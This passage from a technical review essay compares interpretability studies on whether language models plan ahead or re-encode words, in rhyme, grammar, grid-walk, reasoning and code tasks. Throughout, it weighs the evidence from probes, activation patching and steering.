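The models showed some hints of short-range planning. In the 14-billion-parameter model, a feature for "night" sometimes activated before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers injected such features partway through ordinary stories, the larger models more often built a suitable phrase around the word. But these features appeared in only a small minority of couplets, and any planning covered a phrase rather than a whole line.

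### Twenty-three models that all plan?

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a much more positive conclusion. They tested 23 models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and called implicit planning a universal mechanism.

They steered towards a sound, such as "-ight", rather than a particular word. For each pair of sounds, they subtracted the average activations on lines ending in one sound from the average on lines ending in the other. They then added 1.5 times this difference at one token near the end of a new first line. Most models then produced the new sound about as often as they had rhymed correctly without steering. The few exceptions were models that rhyme poorly anyway.

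The test for backward planning deletes the first line of a rhyming pair and the last word of the second, such as "trick" in "And stood for years, enduring every trick", then has the model fill in the ending. If the model often chooses a word ending in "-ick" without the first line to rhyme with, the rest of the second line must favour that sound. All the models did this more often than chance. Lines written under steering favoured the new sound by a similar margin, so the effect is unlikely to come only from the subject matter of the first line.

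The steering result is less convincing as evidence of planning. Steering worked in every model at the last word of the first line, but any model that rhymes must get the sound from that word. Shifting the activations at "brick" towards those of "pain" may make the model continue as though the line had ended in "pain". The model could still pick the rhyme only when it reaches the end of the second line.

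The models differed more at the line break, where steering had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced much of this effect to two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line. On four example couplets, patching only those heads reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect on the next words.

### Readable in many models, used in one

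*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) directly tests whether models use the information present at the line break. It covers 14 models from three families, including Llama-3.1-70B, the largest open model in any of these rhyme studies.

The first test used linear probes to predict the rhyme word from the activations. In the largest model of each family, the probes were clearly more accurate at the line break than at the first token of the new line. This gap grew with model size, from 0.11 to 0.38 in Gemma-3, on a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, the gap was indistinguishable from zero.

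For a patching experiment, they then wrote five pairs of lines that mean nearly the same but call for different rhymes, such as one ending in "fright" and another in "fear", and took 20 samples for each pair. The table shows how often the second line switched to the other rhyme when they replaced the activations in all layers at one position.

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
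|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Patching the line break switched the rhyme in no more than 7% of samples in any of the ten smaller models. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word works in early layers but loses its effect at around layer 30, where patching the line break begins to work. Five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. When Ma and Rui patched only the route through those heads, the rhyme switched in 57% of samples, compared with 63% when they replaced everything at the line break in the best single layer.

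Five pairs is a small sample, and the success rate in that layer ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. But the contrast with the other models is too large to be due to chance. Ma and Rui also computed steering vectors from 1,000 lines, and these gave the same pattern in the three largest models.

How the models divide text into tokens may partly explain the difference. Qwen and Llama treat a comma and the following line break as one token, while Gemma separates them. But the smaller Gemma-3 models also separate them and show no effect, so something else must matter too. Size doesn't explain it, since Llama-3.1-70B has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B, and Maar and colleagues found the effect in a Gemma 2 model with only 9 billion. Something about how Google trained particular models may be responsible, but nobody has identified it.

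Even Gemma-3-27B may not be doing quite what Haiku does. The five heads copy information from the last word to the line break, and that information could be just the rhyme sound. The patching results show that the model later relies on this copy, but not that it has already chosen a word at the line break.

### How much of the disagreement is about definitions?

| Study | Models | What counts as planning | Result on couplets |
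|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | A feature for the exact word that also changes the words before it | None found on one couplet |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, up to 14B | A representation that causes the later rhyme and shapes the line to suit it | The first part in larger models, little of the second |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, up to 32B | The same two parts, tested for a rhyme sound | Both parts in every model |
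| Ma and Rui | 14 models, up to 70B | Activations at a position that determine the later rhyme | At the line break, only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Jacopin | Four models, up to 2.6B | A plan at the line break that determines the rhyme | None found |

Much of the disagreement over whether planning is universal comes from different definitions of planning. Ma and Rui count the last word of the first line as a planning site in most of their models because patching it changes the rhyme. Nainani and colleagues' definition requires a model to choose a word and adapt the line to it. The patching experiment shows neither, so the same models might not be planning by that definition.

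Hanna and Ameisen disagree with Maar and colleagues, although both require forward and backward planning and both tested Qwen3 models. The difference is in their tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it completed the line, which may have hidden a modest contribution from the wording. Maar and colleagues removed the steering, so a small contribution could show up. Their test also counts preparation in the last two or three words, which a model could manage without planning the line from the start. If the two results can be put on a single scale, I read them as suggesting that Qwen3 models prepare a little, late in the line.

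Different definitions can't explain the results at the line break either. Ma and Rui applied the same intervention to all 14 models, and it worked in one. Maar and colleagues used steering and also found a strong effect in Gemma3 27B, but in none of the Qwen3 or Llama models. The studies agree when the question is this specific, and the differences between the models are real.

These studies have not clearly reproduced all three parts of the Haiku finding in any open model. Gemma-3-27B comes closest. It uses information at the line break, and Maar and colleagues found that steering there also affects the wording of the line. However, their main tests concern a sound rather than a particular word.

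### Comparing two numbers

Rhyme allows many good answers, so models might differ more there than on a task with one right answer. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) gave six models a very simple task of the second kind, with questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?". All six preferred the right answer at least 98% of the time.

They then swapped the two numbers to make a question with the opposite answer, and patched one attention head at a time from the original run into the swapped one. Each head's score is

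score = (*z*(patched) − *z*(swapped)) / (*z*(original) − *z*(swapped)),

where *z* measures how strongly the model favours the original answer over the other one. A score of 0 means that the head changes nothing, and 1 means that it restores the original preference completely.

| Model | Layers | Layer of top head | Three highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 24 | 0.37, 0.20, 0.07 |
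| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 17 | 0.32, 0.28, 0.17 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 22 | 0.33, 0.17, 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 18 | 0.22, 0.13, 0.12 |
| Llama3-8B | 32 | 15 | 0.23, 0.09, 0.07 |
| Gemma2-9B | 42 | 25 | 0.08, 0.07, 0.07 |

In the four Qwen models, the top heads sit a little over three fifths of the way through the network. A plot of the activations entering that layer doesn't separate the "yes" questions from the "no" questions, but a plot from a later layer does, so these heads appear to write the answer. In Llama and Gemma, the two groups are already separate before the top head's layer. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models share a circuit that doesn't generalise to Llama or Gemma.

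The scores only partly support this. No head in Gemma scores far above the rest, but Llama's top head scores 0.14 higher than its second, a wider gap than in two of the four Qwen models. The early separation is better evidence about Llama, but it depends on plots of the two directions in which the activations vary most. The answer could also be present earlier in the Qwen models along another direction, where a probe might find it.

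The Qwen models are also less alike than the conclusion suggests. The strongest connection the researchers measured between two heads scored 0.40 in Qwen3-1.7B, 0.15 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.06 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.02 in Qwen3-4B. They didn't trace connections in Llama or Gemma, because they had no clear set of heads to start from. So part of the contrast between families may come from using a method that works best when a few heads account for most of the effect.

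A finding that recurs in four Qwen models may still not recur in Llama or Gemma. This is another reason to give little weight to the DeepSeek model in the Blocksworld check and more to Nemotron and Seed.

### Which claims have carried over

Broad claims about what information a model contains have held up best. Every model these teams tested that rhymes well carries the sound of the first line into the second, and probes can read the upcoming rhyme at the line break in the largest model in each of the three families. Similarly, the convergence of action vectors in Blocksworld has now appeared in models with three different ancestors. Another open reasoning model of similar size would probably show it too.

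Claims about where a model does something, or which components it uses, have mostly failed to hold across model families. They have held more often within a family, but not reliably. For example, Gemma-3-27B uses the line break, but Gemma-3-12B doesn't. Even among Trott's near-identical Pythia models, the layer of a simple attention head varied with the random seed.

The most important claim about QwQ is that it uses the information it encodes, and the rhyme studies give reason to doubt that other models do the same. At least six of Ma and Rui's 14 models hold clearly readable information about the rhyme at the line break, but only one relies on it there. The others get the same information from the last word. Similarly, in Blocksworld, Nemotron might form a good vector for picking up at the word "attack" but still choose its moves by looking back at the rules in the prompt. The analogy isn't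 exact, because the line break may hold only a spare copy of the rhyme, while the action vectors are at the words the model is reasoning about. But until someone steers a second model, the claim that re-encoding improves planning should be limited to QwQ-32B.

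## Does the same mechanism serve other tasks?

Kharlapenko and colleagues studied re-encoding only in block puzzles. The finding would matter far more if QwQ-32B also re-encoded familiar words whenever a text gives them new meanings, as a contract does when it defines "delivery". The evidence on other tasks comes from other researchers, who mostly used smaller models.

### New meanings from a walk over a hidden grid

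The finding most similar to the Blocksworld one comes from Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*. They placed unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a square grid. Then they moved at random between neighbouring words, listing each word they reached, and gave Llama-3.1-8B the list but not the grid. The model's task was to continue the list with a neighbour of the last word.

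For each word, they averaged the activations over the latest 50 tokens, then plotted the averages along the two directions of greatest variation. Once the list was long enough, the words in the plot formed a slightly irregular grid. In another version, the words were arranged on a hidden ring. "Apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as their everyday meanings would suggest, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides, matching their positions on the ring. In Blocksworld, too, the words separate by role only in the deeper layers.

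To measure the match between representations and layout, Park and colleagues used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

*E* = Σ over *i*, *j* of *A*ᵢⱼ · ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖²

Here *h*ᵢ is the averaged representation of word *i*, and *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar representations. Suppose "apple", "car" and "bird" stand in a line in that order, and each representation is a single number. With the values 0, 1 and 2, the two neighbouring pairs contribute 1 + 1 = 2. With 0, 2 and 1, they contribute 4 + 1 = 5. (The formula counts each pair twice, which doubles both totals.)

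The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues infer that the model first learns the layout and then uses it to choose valid words. Altering the representations along the plotted directions also affected accuracy, though they describe that test as preliminary.

Their result was more complicated for the days of the week, whose representations already form a circle in calendar order. When they put the days on a ring in scrambled order, the two main directions in the representations still showed the ordinary week, and the scrambled ring appeared only in the third and fourth. But with enough context, the model followed the scrambled order. A new meaning can therefore exist alongside the old one, and the same may be true of "attack" in a Blocksworld trace.

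The ICLR Blogposts article on induction circuits disputes that the model needs the grid. These circuits copy whatever followed a word earlier in the text. In a random walk, that is always one of the word's neighbours, so it is a valid answer. The article reports that disabling the attention heads in these circuits substantially reduced performance. The grid shape could then be a by-product of attention mixing each word with the one before it.

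Park and colleagues rejected copying because accuracy didn't rise along the curve that simple memorisation would produce. But their curves assume that a model copies perfectly after seeing a word once or twice. Real attention heads may copy unreliably at first and improve with more examples, so the mismatch isn't strong evidence against copying.

### Can models use the new meanings for something else?

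If the model has learned where each word stands, it should be able to answer other questions about the layout. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three Gemma 3 models, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and on OLMo 2 13B. The layouts were grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. The words' representations generally came to match the hidden layout, as Park and colleagues had found, although in some cases the match later faded.

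Their first experiment varied only the timing of the model's answer. In the immediate version, the walk was part of the model's own reply, so the next token had to be a neighbour of the last word. In the delayed version, the walk was in the user's message, and several formatting tokens came between the last word and the answer. The researchers ran 1,000 random assignments of words for each model and layout. The models reliably named a valid neighbour in the immediate version but struggled in the delayed one.

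The representations matched the layout about equally well in both versions, and if anything slightly better in the delayed one. Lengthening the walk to 1,500 steps didn't help either. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely inert, meaning the information is present but plays no causal role in the answer.

Copying would also explain this contrast. An induction circuit works when the text ends with the word whose neighbour the model needs, as it does in the immediate version. The delayed version ends with a formatting token instead. If copying explains the contrast, the models may not have used the grid-shaped representations in either version. Lepori and colleagues didn't alter the representations, so their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

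In their second test, adaptive world modelling, the prompt follows the walk with up to ten pairs of words that illustrate a rule the walk doesn't contain, such as "move two places down the grid". The model then has to apply the rule to a new word. Since the words are arbitrary, it can't work out the answer without knowing their positions on the grid.

All four models did poorly. Their best score on the grids was about 40%, which they reached on the 16-word grid for moving both one and two places down. Guessing does nearly as well. For one place down, a model that picks any word it has seen next to the given word scores 33% on the 16-word grid and over 50% on a line. For two places down, the six examples and the question use 13 of the 16 words. The answer is one of the remaining three, so a model that picks an unused word is right a third of the time. Lepori and colleagues call 40% nontrivial,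 but the models may have used little knowledge of the grid to reach it.

The models did much better when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, and some exceeded 75% on the 16-word grid, so the rule itself wasn't the main obstacle. The researchers found that the words' representations matched the layout less well in the examples than in the walk, and they take this as a sign that the models fail to carry the new meanings over. But an example of the two-place rule puts each word beside a word that isn't its neighbour on the grid, so if attention to adjacent words creates the grid shape, the examples would blur that shape automatically.

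Four reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, did better. Several clearly beat the open models on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models scored at or near 100% when the prompt gave the coordinates, so they too could apply the rule. They usually recognised that a walk came from a grid, though the researchers accepted any answer that mentioned a grid of the right size, even if it misplaced the words. Telling the models the size of the grid improved their scores, but not to 100%.

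Written reasoning doesn't fully explain this success. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning usually lowered its accuracy, but switching off reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes raised its accuracy, most clearly when it had to name the next word on a line. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash may then rely on its internal representations instead of faulty written reasoning. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

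### How this fits with Blocksworld

The two findings are compatible. Steering raised QwQ's accuracy by less than two percentage points on average, so the representation has little effect, and the model may solve most of its puzzles by rereading the rules and its own notes.

A Blocksworld prompt also states every rule, and "attack" has the same role throughout, while the grid task requires the model to infer the layout from a bare list and then use it in a new way. QwQ's vectors took around 7,000 tokens of reasoning to settle. The open models in the grid experiments did no written reasoning and saw walks of at most about 1,600 steps. Any of these differences could explain why one study found a benefit and the other found almost none.

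A researcher could test whether QwQ uses its encoding of the actions in a new task or looks up the written words in the earlier text. After 7,000 tokens of a Blocksworld trace, the researcher would ask QwQ to complete a pattern in which each action is followed by the one that undoes it. Given that "attack" goes with "succumb", QwQ would have to say what goes with "overcome". The correct answer is "feast", since unstacking undoes stacking. At the word "overcome" in that question only, the researcher would replace the vector for stacking with the one for picking up. If QwQ then answered "succumb", it would be using the encoding. If it still answered "feast", it would probably be looking up the written word. Swapping in vectors of the same size that represent no action would show how much the disturbance itself affects the answer.

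The reverse experiment would give QwQ the grid task and let it reason at length. Its weights are open, so researchers could check whether the words in its trace keep the grid-shaped representations, and whether swapping two of those representations changes the answer. QwQ might also succeed by writing out which word is next to which. In that case, the written text would make the information usable, and the re-encoding would be unnecessary.

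### Planning a noun before choosing its article

Re-encoding and planning ahead are both candidates for a general mechanism. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models did little to shape a line of verse to fit its coming rhyme. They also tested the same model family on three small grammar problems in which the model has to know a later word to get an earlier one right.

| Choice | Example | Number of examples | Best result on the rarer form | Effect of altering planning features |
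|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | "Someone who handles financial records is", then "an accountant" | 458 | Over 80% | Large for "an", almost none for "a" |
| "is" or "are" | "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", then "is 1" | 360 | 100% | Clear for "is", little for "are" |
| "el" or "la" | A Spanish description of an octopus, then "el pulpo" | 411 | No higher than 60% | Little for either |

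The smallest model to succeed on "an" had 14 billion parameters. The two smallest models tested, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion, always chose "a". In the "is" task, small models wrote things like "there are 1 dog", with the right number after the wrong verb, so their errors didn't come from the arithmetic.

Inside the 14-billion-parameter model, a feature for "accountant" was active before the model had written "a" or "an". It strengthened other features that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen found that switching off such planning features in examples the models had got right made "an" less likely, while multiplying their activations by five in examples the models had got wrong made it much more likely. Boosting randomly chosen features did not improve the models' performance.

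The "accountant" feature raises the probability of "an" mostly through intermediate features, rather than directly by resembling the model's output vector for "an", which would involve no planning. The researchers tested this by boosting the planning features while holding all the others fixed, and the effect was much weaker. The model could instead be treating "an accountant" as a single unit, but the researchers reply that it also plans for "is 1 dog left", which is much less likely to be a single unit.

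The same model family thus plans for the English article but hardly at all for the Spanish one. Although the Spanish prompts had almost the same format, far fewer planning features were active, and those that appeared often represented the *English* word, which has no grammatical gender. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen-3 may simply be weaker in Spanish. Other models do share grammatical mechanisms between the two languages. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work that found consistent circuits for subject-verb agreement in English and Spanish in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, including a direction for number that didn't depend on the language.

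Hanna and Ameisen also tested for a looser kind of planning. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second that introduced an animal. A probe on the last token of the prompt could often predict which of four common animals would appear. They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The story switched to the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases in every model. The models might have used information stored at other tokens, but the information the probe read at this one had little effect on which animal appeared.

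They conclude that the models have "piecemeal planning abilities" and no unified mechanism for planning. The successful cases share a pattern, in which features for the planned word activate features that prepare the text before it. But a model seems to learn this pattern separately for each task, and sooner when the task is common in its training data. If the same is true of re-encoding, a task's frequency in the training data would predict where re-encoding occurs better than the task's logical similarity to Blocksworld. Legal texts often redefine words, so re-encoding might occur there too, though nobody has tested this.

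### How far ahead a model prepares

How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on each of several tasks, including continuing sentences in an artificial grammar and finding a path through a network of numbered points, given a shuffled list of the connections.

They compressed the activations from the prompt into one of a limited set of codes, and did the same for the last layer's activations at each later token. Then they measured the mutual information between the two codes:

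*I*(*A*; *B*) = Σ over *a*, *b* of *p*(*a*, *b*) · log[ *p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) · *p*(*b*)) ]

Here *p*(*a*, *b*) is how often codes *a* and *b* occur together, and *p*(*a*) and *p*(*b*) are how often each occurs overall. The result is 0 if the codes are independent, and grows as knowing one code makes the other easier to predict.

In the grammar task, the prompt's activations were informative mainly about the next few tokens. Ten tokens later, the mutual information had fallen to about a fifth of its starting value. In the path-finding task, it stayed high along the whole path. On short paths, with two points between start and goal, the activations were more informative about the second point than the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, as a person might.

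They also built networks with two correct paths and one decoy that shared only their endpoints. When a model had solved a short puzzle, its activations from the prompt carried six to eight times as much information about the correct path it didn't take as about the decoy. On longer puzzles the ratio was only 1.5 to 1.8. So the models seem to represent alternative paths, but much less clearly when the problem is harder.

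Mutual information, like probe accuracy, measures association, so these results don't show that the models used the information. Each task also had its own model, so the experiment shows that training on different tasks produces different horizons, but it can't show whether one model adjusts its horizon as it moves from grammar to path-finding. Such adjustment matters more for a general-purpose model like QwQ. Still, a horizon measured on Blocksworld, where each move limits the next, would be a poor estimate for ordinary prose.

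### Shared components without a shared mechanism

Researchers have also found the circuits for two tasks and counted the components they share. Li and Subramani cite earlier work on GPT-2 Medium, in which the circuits for a task about who received an object and a task about the colours of objects shared 78% of their attention heads. This overlap may mean that the model solves both tasks in the same way, but it does not prove it.

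In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) show why that conclusion needs more evidence. They studied five models on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, completing sentences with the right name, a multiple-choice question about colours, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the most important tenth of the model's parts. A task's circuit consists of the parts that were selected in at least half of its examples. They did this for whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and separately for the individual neurons inside the MLP blocks, estimating importance with two automated methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

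| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's important parts that belong to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Nearly the same components matter in every example of a task, but these component circuits are hardly specific to it. Removing the circuit for science questions damages addition about as much as removing the circuit for addition does. By contrast, removing a task's own neurons damages that task far more than removing another task's neurons does, but few of them recur from one example to the next.

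Li and Subramani measure overlap by dividing the number of parts two circuits share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 20 components each, with 14 in common, would score 14/26, or 0.54. With EAP-IG, component circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, even though some of the tasks have nothing obvious in common.

A component can belong to two tasks' circuits simply because every task depends on it. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits. Of these, 14 were MLP blocks, which may do general work such as turning tokens into a usable form. The other three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Removing a component that every task depends on would disrupt both tasks, but that wouldn't show that the model performs them in the same way.

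Another reason for caution is that two tasks may share a large component but use different parts of it. One MLP block, for example, contains thousands of neurons. Among the neuron circuits, only those for the easy and hard science questions overlapped noticeably, and both sets of questions come from the same benchmark.

The choice of method affects the resulting circuit even more than the choice of task. EAP-IG and RelP produced component circuits for the same task that overlapped by only 0.23, less than half the overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks. Two studies may therefore report different circuits only because they used different methods.

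These results can be reconciled with those of Rai and colleagues, who found that a circuit for addition failed completely on a task about objects in boxes, because the two studies ran different tests. Rai and colleagues disabled everything except the circuit, while Li and Subramani removed only the circuit. Two tasks can share most of their essential components and still each need a few that the other doesn't need. Addition fits this description well. When only the components it didn't share with another task were removed, addition lost 95% of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost just 25%.

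Shared components could also be evidence of generality. Li and Subramani allow that models may learn reusable operations, such as retrieving an item from earlier in the text, and that these may explain how models handle new tasks. To establish generality, a researcher would have to show that the shared component does the same job in both tasks, for instance by transplanting its activations from one to the other and predicting the resulting answer. Li and Subramani add that their findings apply less directly to interventions on directions in the activations, such as the Blocksworld vectors, since a direction can be much more specific than the component that writes it.

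### Directions for steps of reasoning

Unlike picking up a block, steps such as recalling a rule, splitting a problem into parts or abandoning a failed attempt occur in almost any long argument. Some researchers therefore look for representations of these steps across many problems at once.

*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) divides reasoning traces into eight operations, including extracting facts from the question, decomposing the problem, recalling a formula, deduction and arithmetic. The traces came from Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 31B on mathematics problems and questions that require a theorem. GPT-5 labelled the passages by operation. On a sample of 84 passages, its label matched the majority of human annotators 76% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

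They then trained probes to recognise each operation from the activations. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random example of the operation above a random example of something else. Guessing gives 0.5. For Qwen3-8B, the probes averaged 0.94. A classifier given only the words reached 0.85, and one given only the passage's position in the trace reached 0.72. Most of the information is therefore available from the text, but the activations add some.

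These probes transfer to other question sets. Without retraining, the Qwen3-8B probes scored 0.95 on another set of mathematics problems and 0.94 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. This is better evidence of generality across tasks than any of the Blocksworld results. The range of tasks is still fairly narrow, since science questions often involve formulas and calculation too. Jeong and colleagues caution that the pattern may differ in planning, programming or everyday reasoning.

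The ability to *read* the operation transfers, but the researchers didn't steer with the directions or test whether they affect the answer. Blocking attention to the 30 tokens before a passage weakened the representation of the operation at the start of the passage, so earlier text helps to create it. The probes worked nearly as well on passages with factual errors (0.96) as on sound passages from the same failed traces (0.97). A model can evidently represent "deduction" while deducing something false, just as QwQ's action vectors converge in traces that end in failure.

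Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, tested whether a readable direction is also useful. They trained a model with only 3 million parameters on a puzzle in which it combines six numbers to reach a target and can backtrack from dead ends. After every step, a researcher can determine from the rules whether the target is still reachable. By the end of a trace, probes predicted with an AUROC of about 0.94 whether the final answer would be correct.

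Steering along these directions didn't help. Nwadike and colleagues tried three ways of finding a direction, including optimising it directly to make correct answers more likely. They varied the layer, component, token, strength and frequency of the intervention. When they compared different numbers of attention heads, the best results came from 256 test puzzles, where steering corrected five answers and made three or four others wrong. Steering more often mostly made the results worse.

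This result is a reason not to assume that a readable "on the right track" signal can improve reasoning, but it doesn't rule out small benefits. The largest average gain in the Blocksworld study, 1.8 points, would be fewer than five puzzles out of 256. The researchers ran these smaller tests to decide which effects to test at a larger scale, so they could easily have missed a gain of that size. They also used only one task and one tiny model, so the tests don't show whether a correctness direction from one task would work on another.

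Even closely related behaviours may need different steering directions. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports experiments on three 32-billion-parameter models, in which a direction for committing to an answer rather than backtracking was used to change how confident the models said they were. It had only 6% to 19% of the effect of a direction made for confidence when used to lower stated confidence, and 31% to 59% when used to raise it. The second range overstates its relative effect, because answers that already had high confidence left little room for either direction to work. Among answers with lower initial confidence, the confidence direction was far more effective.

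*Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) reports a more positive result for a steering vector that researchers fitted during training on mathematics. With no further training, the vector also improved four small models on logic questions and on a programming benchmark, where the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts rose by 1.5 to 3 points. This is causal evidence of transfer between quite different tasks. But the researchers optimised the vector for performance rather than deriving it from a particular operation, so it may promote a general habit, such as working more carefully, that helps with almost anything. Its usefulness on several tasks therefore doesn't show what mechanism those tasks share. The Blocksworld vectors, by contrast, have a clear intended meaning, but no one has shown that they are useful anywhere else.

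## What would a test on code require?

Programming lies between Blocksworld and open-ended reasoning. A programming language has exact rules, and a computer can run the program, but there is no limit on what a program can be about or how it can be designed. Code therefore has only some of the five properties that made Blocksworld easy to study.

| Property of Blocksworld | Does code keep it? |
|---|---|
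| Closed list of concepts | No. The language has a short list of keywords, but programmers keep defining new functions and types of data. |
| A recognisable word for each concept | Partly. A search finds every call to a function, but not every line that guards against charging a customer twice. |
| Complete rules | Mostly. The language settles what each line does, though not what the program is for. |
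| Relabelling that leaves the task unchanged | Yes, if the researcher also renames everything in the documentation and examples. |
| Automatic check of the answer | Partly. Tests catch errors only in the cases they cover. |

A researcher can restore the closed list by having the model work with one small library, a set of ready-made functions. Nobody seems to have repeated the Blocksworld experiment this way, but existing work on code suggests how to do it and what might go wrong.

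### Planning in sixty short programs

Besides the carrot couplet, Nainani and colleagues studied 60 basic Python problems that the instruction-trained version of Gemma-2-2B solves. The problems come from MBPP, a collection that gives a short description and a few tests for each one. The researchers found planning in 13 problems and improvisation in 11, and gave the other 36 neither label.

One problem asks for a function that sorts pairs such as ('English', 88) by their second value. Python counts from 0, so the second value is item 1, and the model correctly writes `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`. The researchers examined the model when it had written `sorted(marks` and was about to write the comma.

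1. They selected the features that contribute most to predicting the comma. The features come from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations down into a few active parts.
2. They looked for features among these that promote a token from later in the answer. A feature active at the word "sorted" promoted "1" above all other tokens.
3. They suppressed the features for "1" and let the model continue. It closed the bracket instead of writing the comma. The resulting program sorts by subject name and fails the tests.

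Nainani and colleagues conclude that the model writes the comma because it is preparing to refer to item 1. That is plausible, but closing the bracket ends the expression, so "1" would disappear whatever made the model close it. Suppressing unrelated features equally strongly would show whether the effect is specific to the features for "1".

The researchers answer "can't say" when a result has another obvious explanation. In a problem about divisible numbers, suppressing features for an upcoming "for" removed the word from the program. But "for" had already appeared in the text, so the features might have reflected the earlier word rather than a plan. In another problem, suppressing features for a minus sign made the model write line after line of quotation marks. This shows that the intervention broke the model, so it isn't evidence of planning. A third case had both problems, since the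 suppressed features were for an opening bracket that was already in the prompt, and the model then produced a stream of the word "the".

The model's base version solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. If its six failures had been distributed at random among the 24 problems, there would have been about a 1% chance that all six were planning problems. But the planning problems may just be harder. In one of them, the base model had features for both the right formula and a wrong one, and suppressing the features for the wrong one made it write the correct program. This is better evidence than the sorting example, because arbitrary damage to a model rarely makes it correct a faulty program.

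### What models encode about a program

Planning a token a few steps ahead is different from re-encoding a word. Research on variables comes closer to the Blocksworld question. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) studied eleven roles that variables play, taken from the psychology of programming. A "most-wanted holder", for example, keeps the best value found so far, such as the lowest price in a list, and a "gatherer" adds values up. They labelled the roles automatically in 126,926 files of real code and trained probes on five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. The probes ranked a variable with a given role above a similar variable without it about 91% of the time.

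The probes may partly detect the context around a role instead of the role itself. When the researchers edited programs so that a variable lost its role, the probes gave the original a higher score in 81% to 88% of pairs. But they still classified about 70% of the edited programs as having the role.

The results also depended on where the researchers read the activations. The probes could barely distinguish original from edited programs at the variable's name (50% to 59% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%), but they succeeded 79% to 92% of the time at the end of the statement. In a line like `best = max(best, price)`, the name comes before the expression that reveals its role. The Blocksworld study read activations at each action's name and the token before it, and doing the same in code could miss much of the information about a variable's role.

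Vasson and colleagues then added or removed directions for these roles while three Gemma models wrote programs. Removal eliminated the role in 244 of 387 cases, but only 21 of those programs passed their tests. Some failures are expected because a program that needs a running minimum may not work without one. Adding a direction produced a working program with the intended role only 0.9 to 1.9 percentage points more often than adding a random direction, and the 95% interval included zero in all three models. The samples were too small to rule out a benefit as slight as the one in Blocksworld.

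A model might also use a function's role without storing it at the function's name. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) reports that probes recovered a program's complete state, the current value of every variable, only 8.9% of the time, although interventions on the model still had the predicted effects. The paper concludes that the model looks up the values it needs instead of keeping a full record.

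A probe may be able to read information from a model's activations before the model can use it. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models short programs whose answer was a single digit. At each layer, they trained a probe to read the answer. They also copied the activations into a prompt that contained the question but not the code, and checked whether the model's remaining layers could produce the answer. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers, the probe succeeded an average of 10.7 layers earlier than the copying test.

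This gap helped explain why the model handled loops better than the same steps written out one by one. The answer became readable at similar depths in both, but in the written-out version it more often failed to become usable. In 70 written-out programs that the model had got wrong, copying in the output of two late MLPs from its run on the matching loop corrected 13 answers, while copying from a random program corrected none.

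### Does a sign of correctness carry over?

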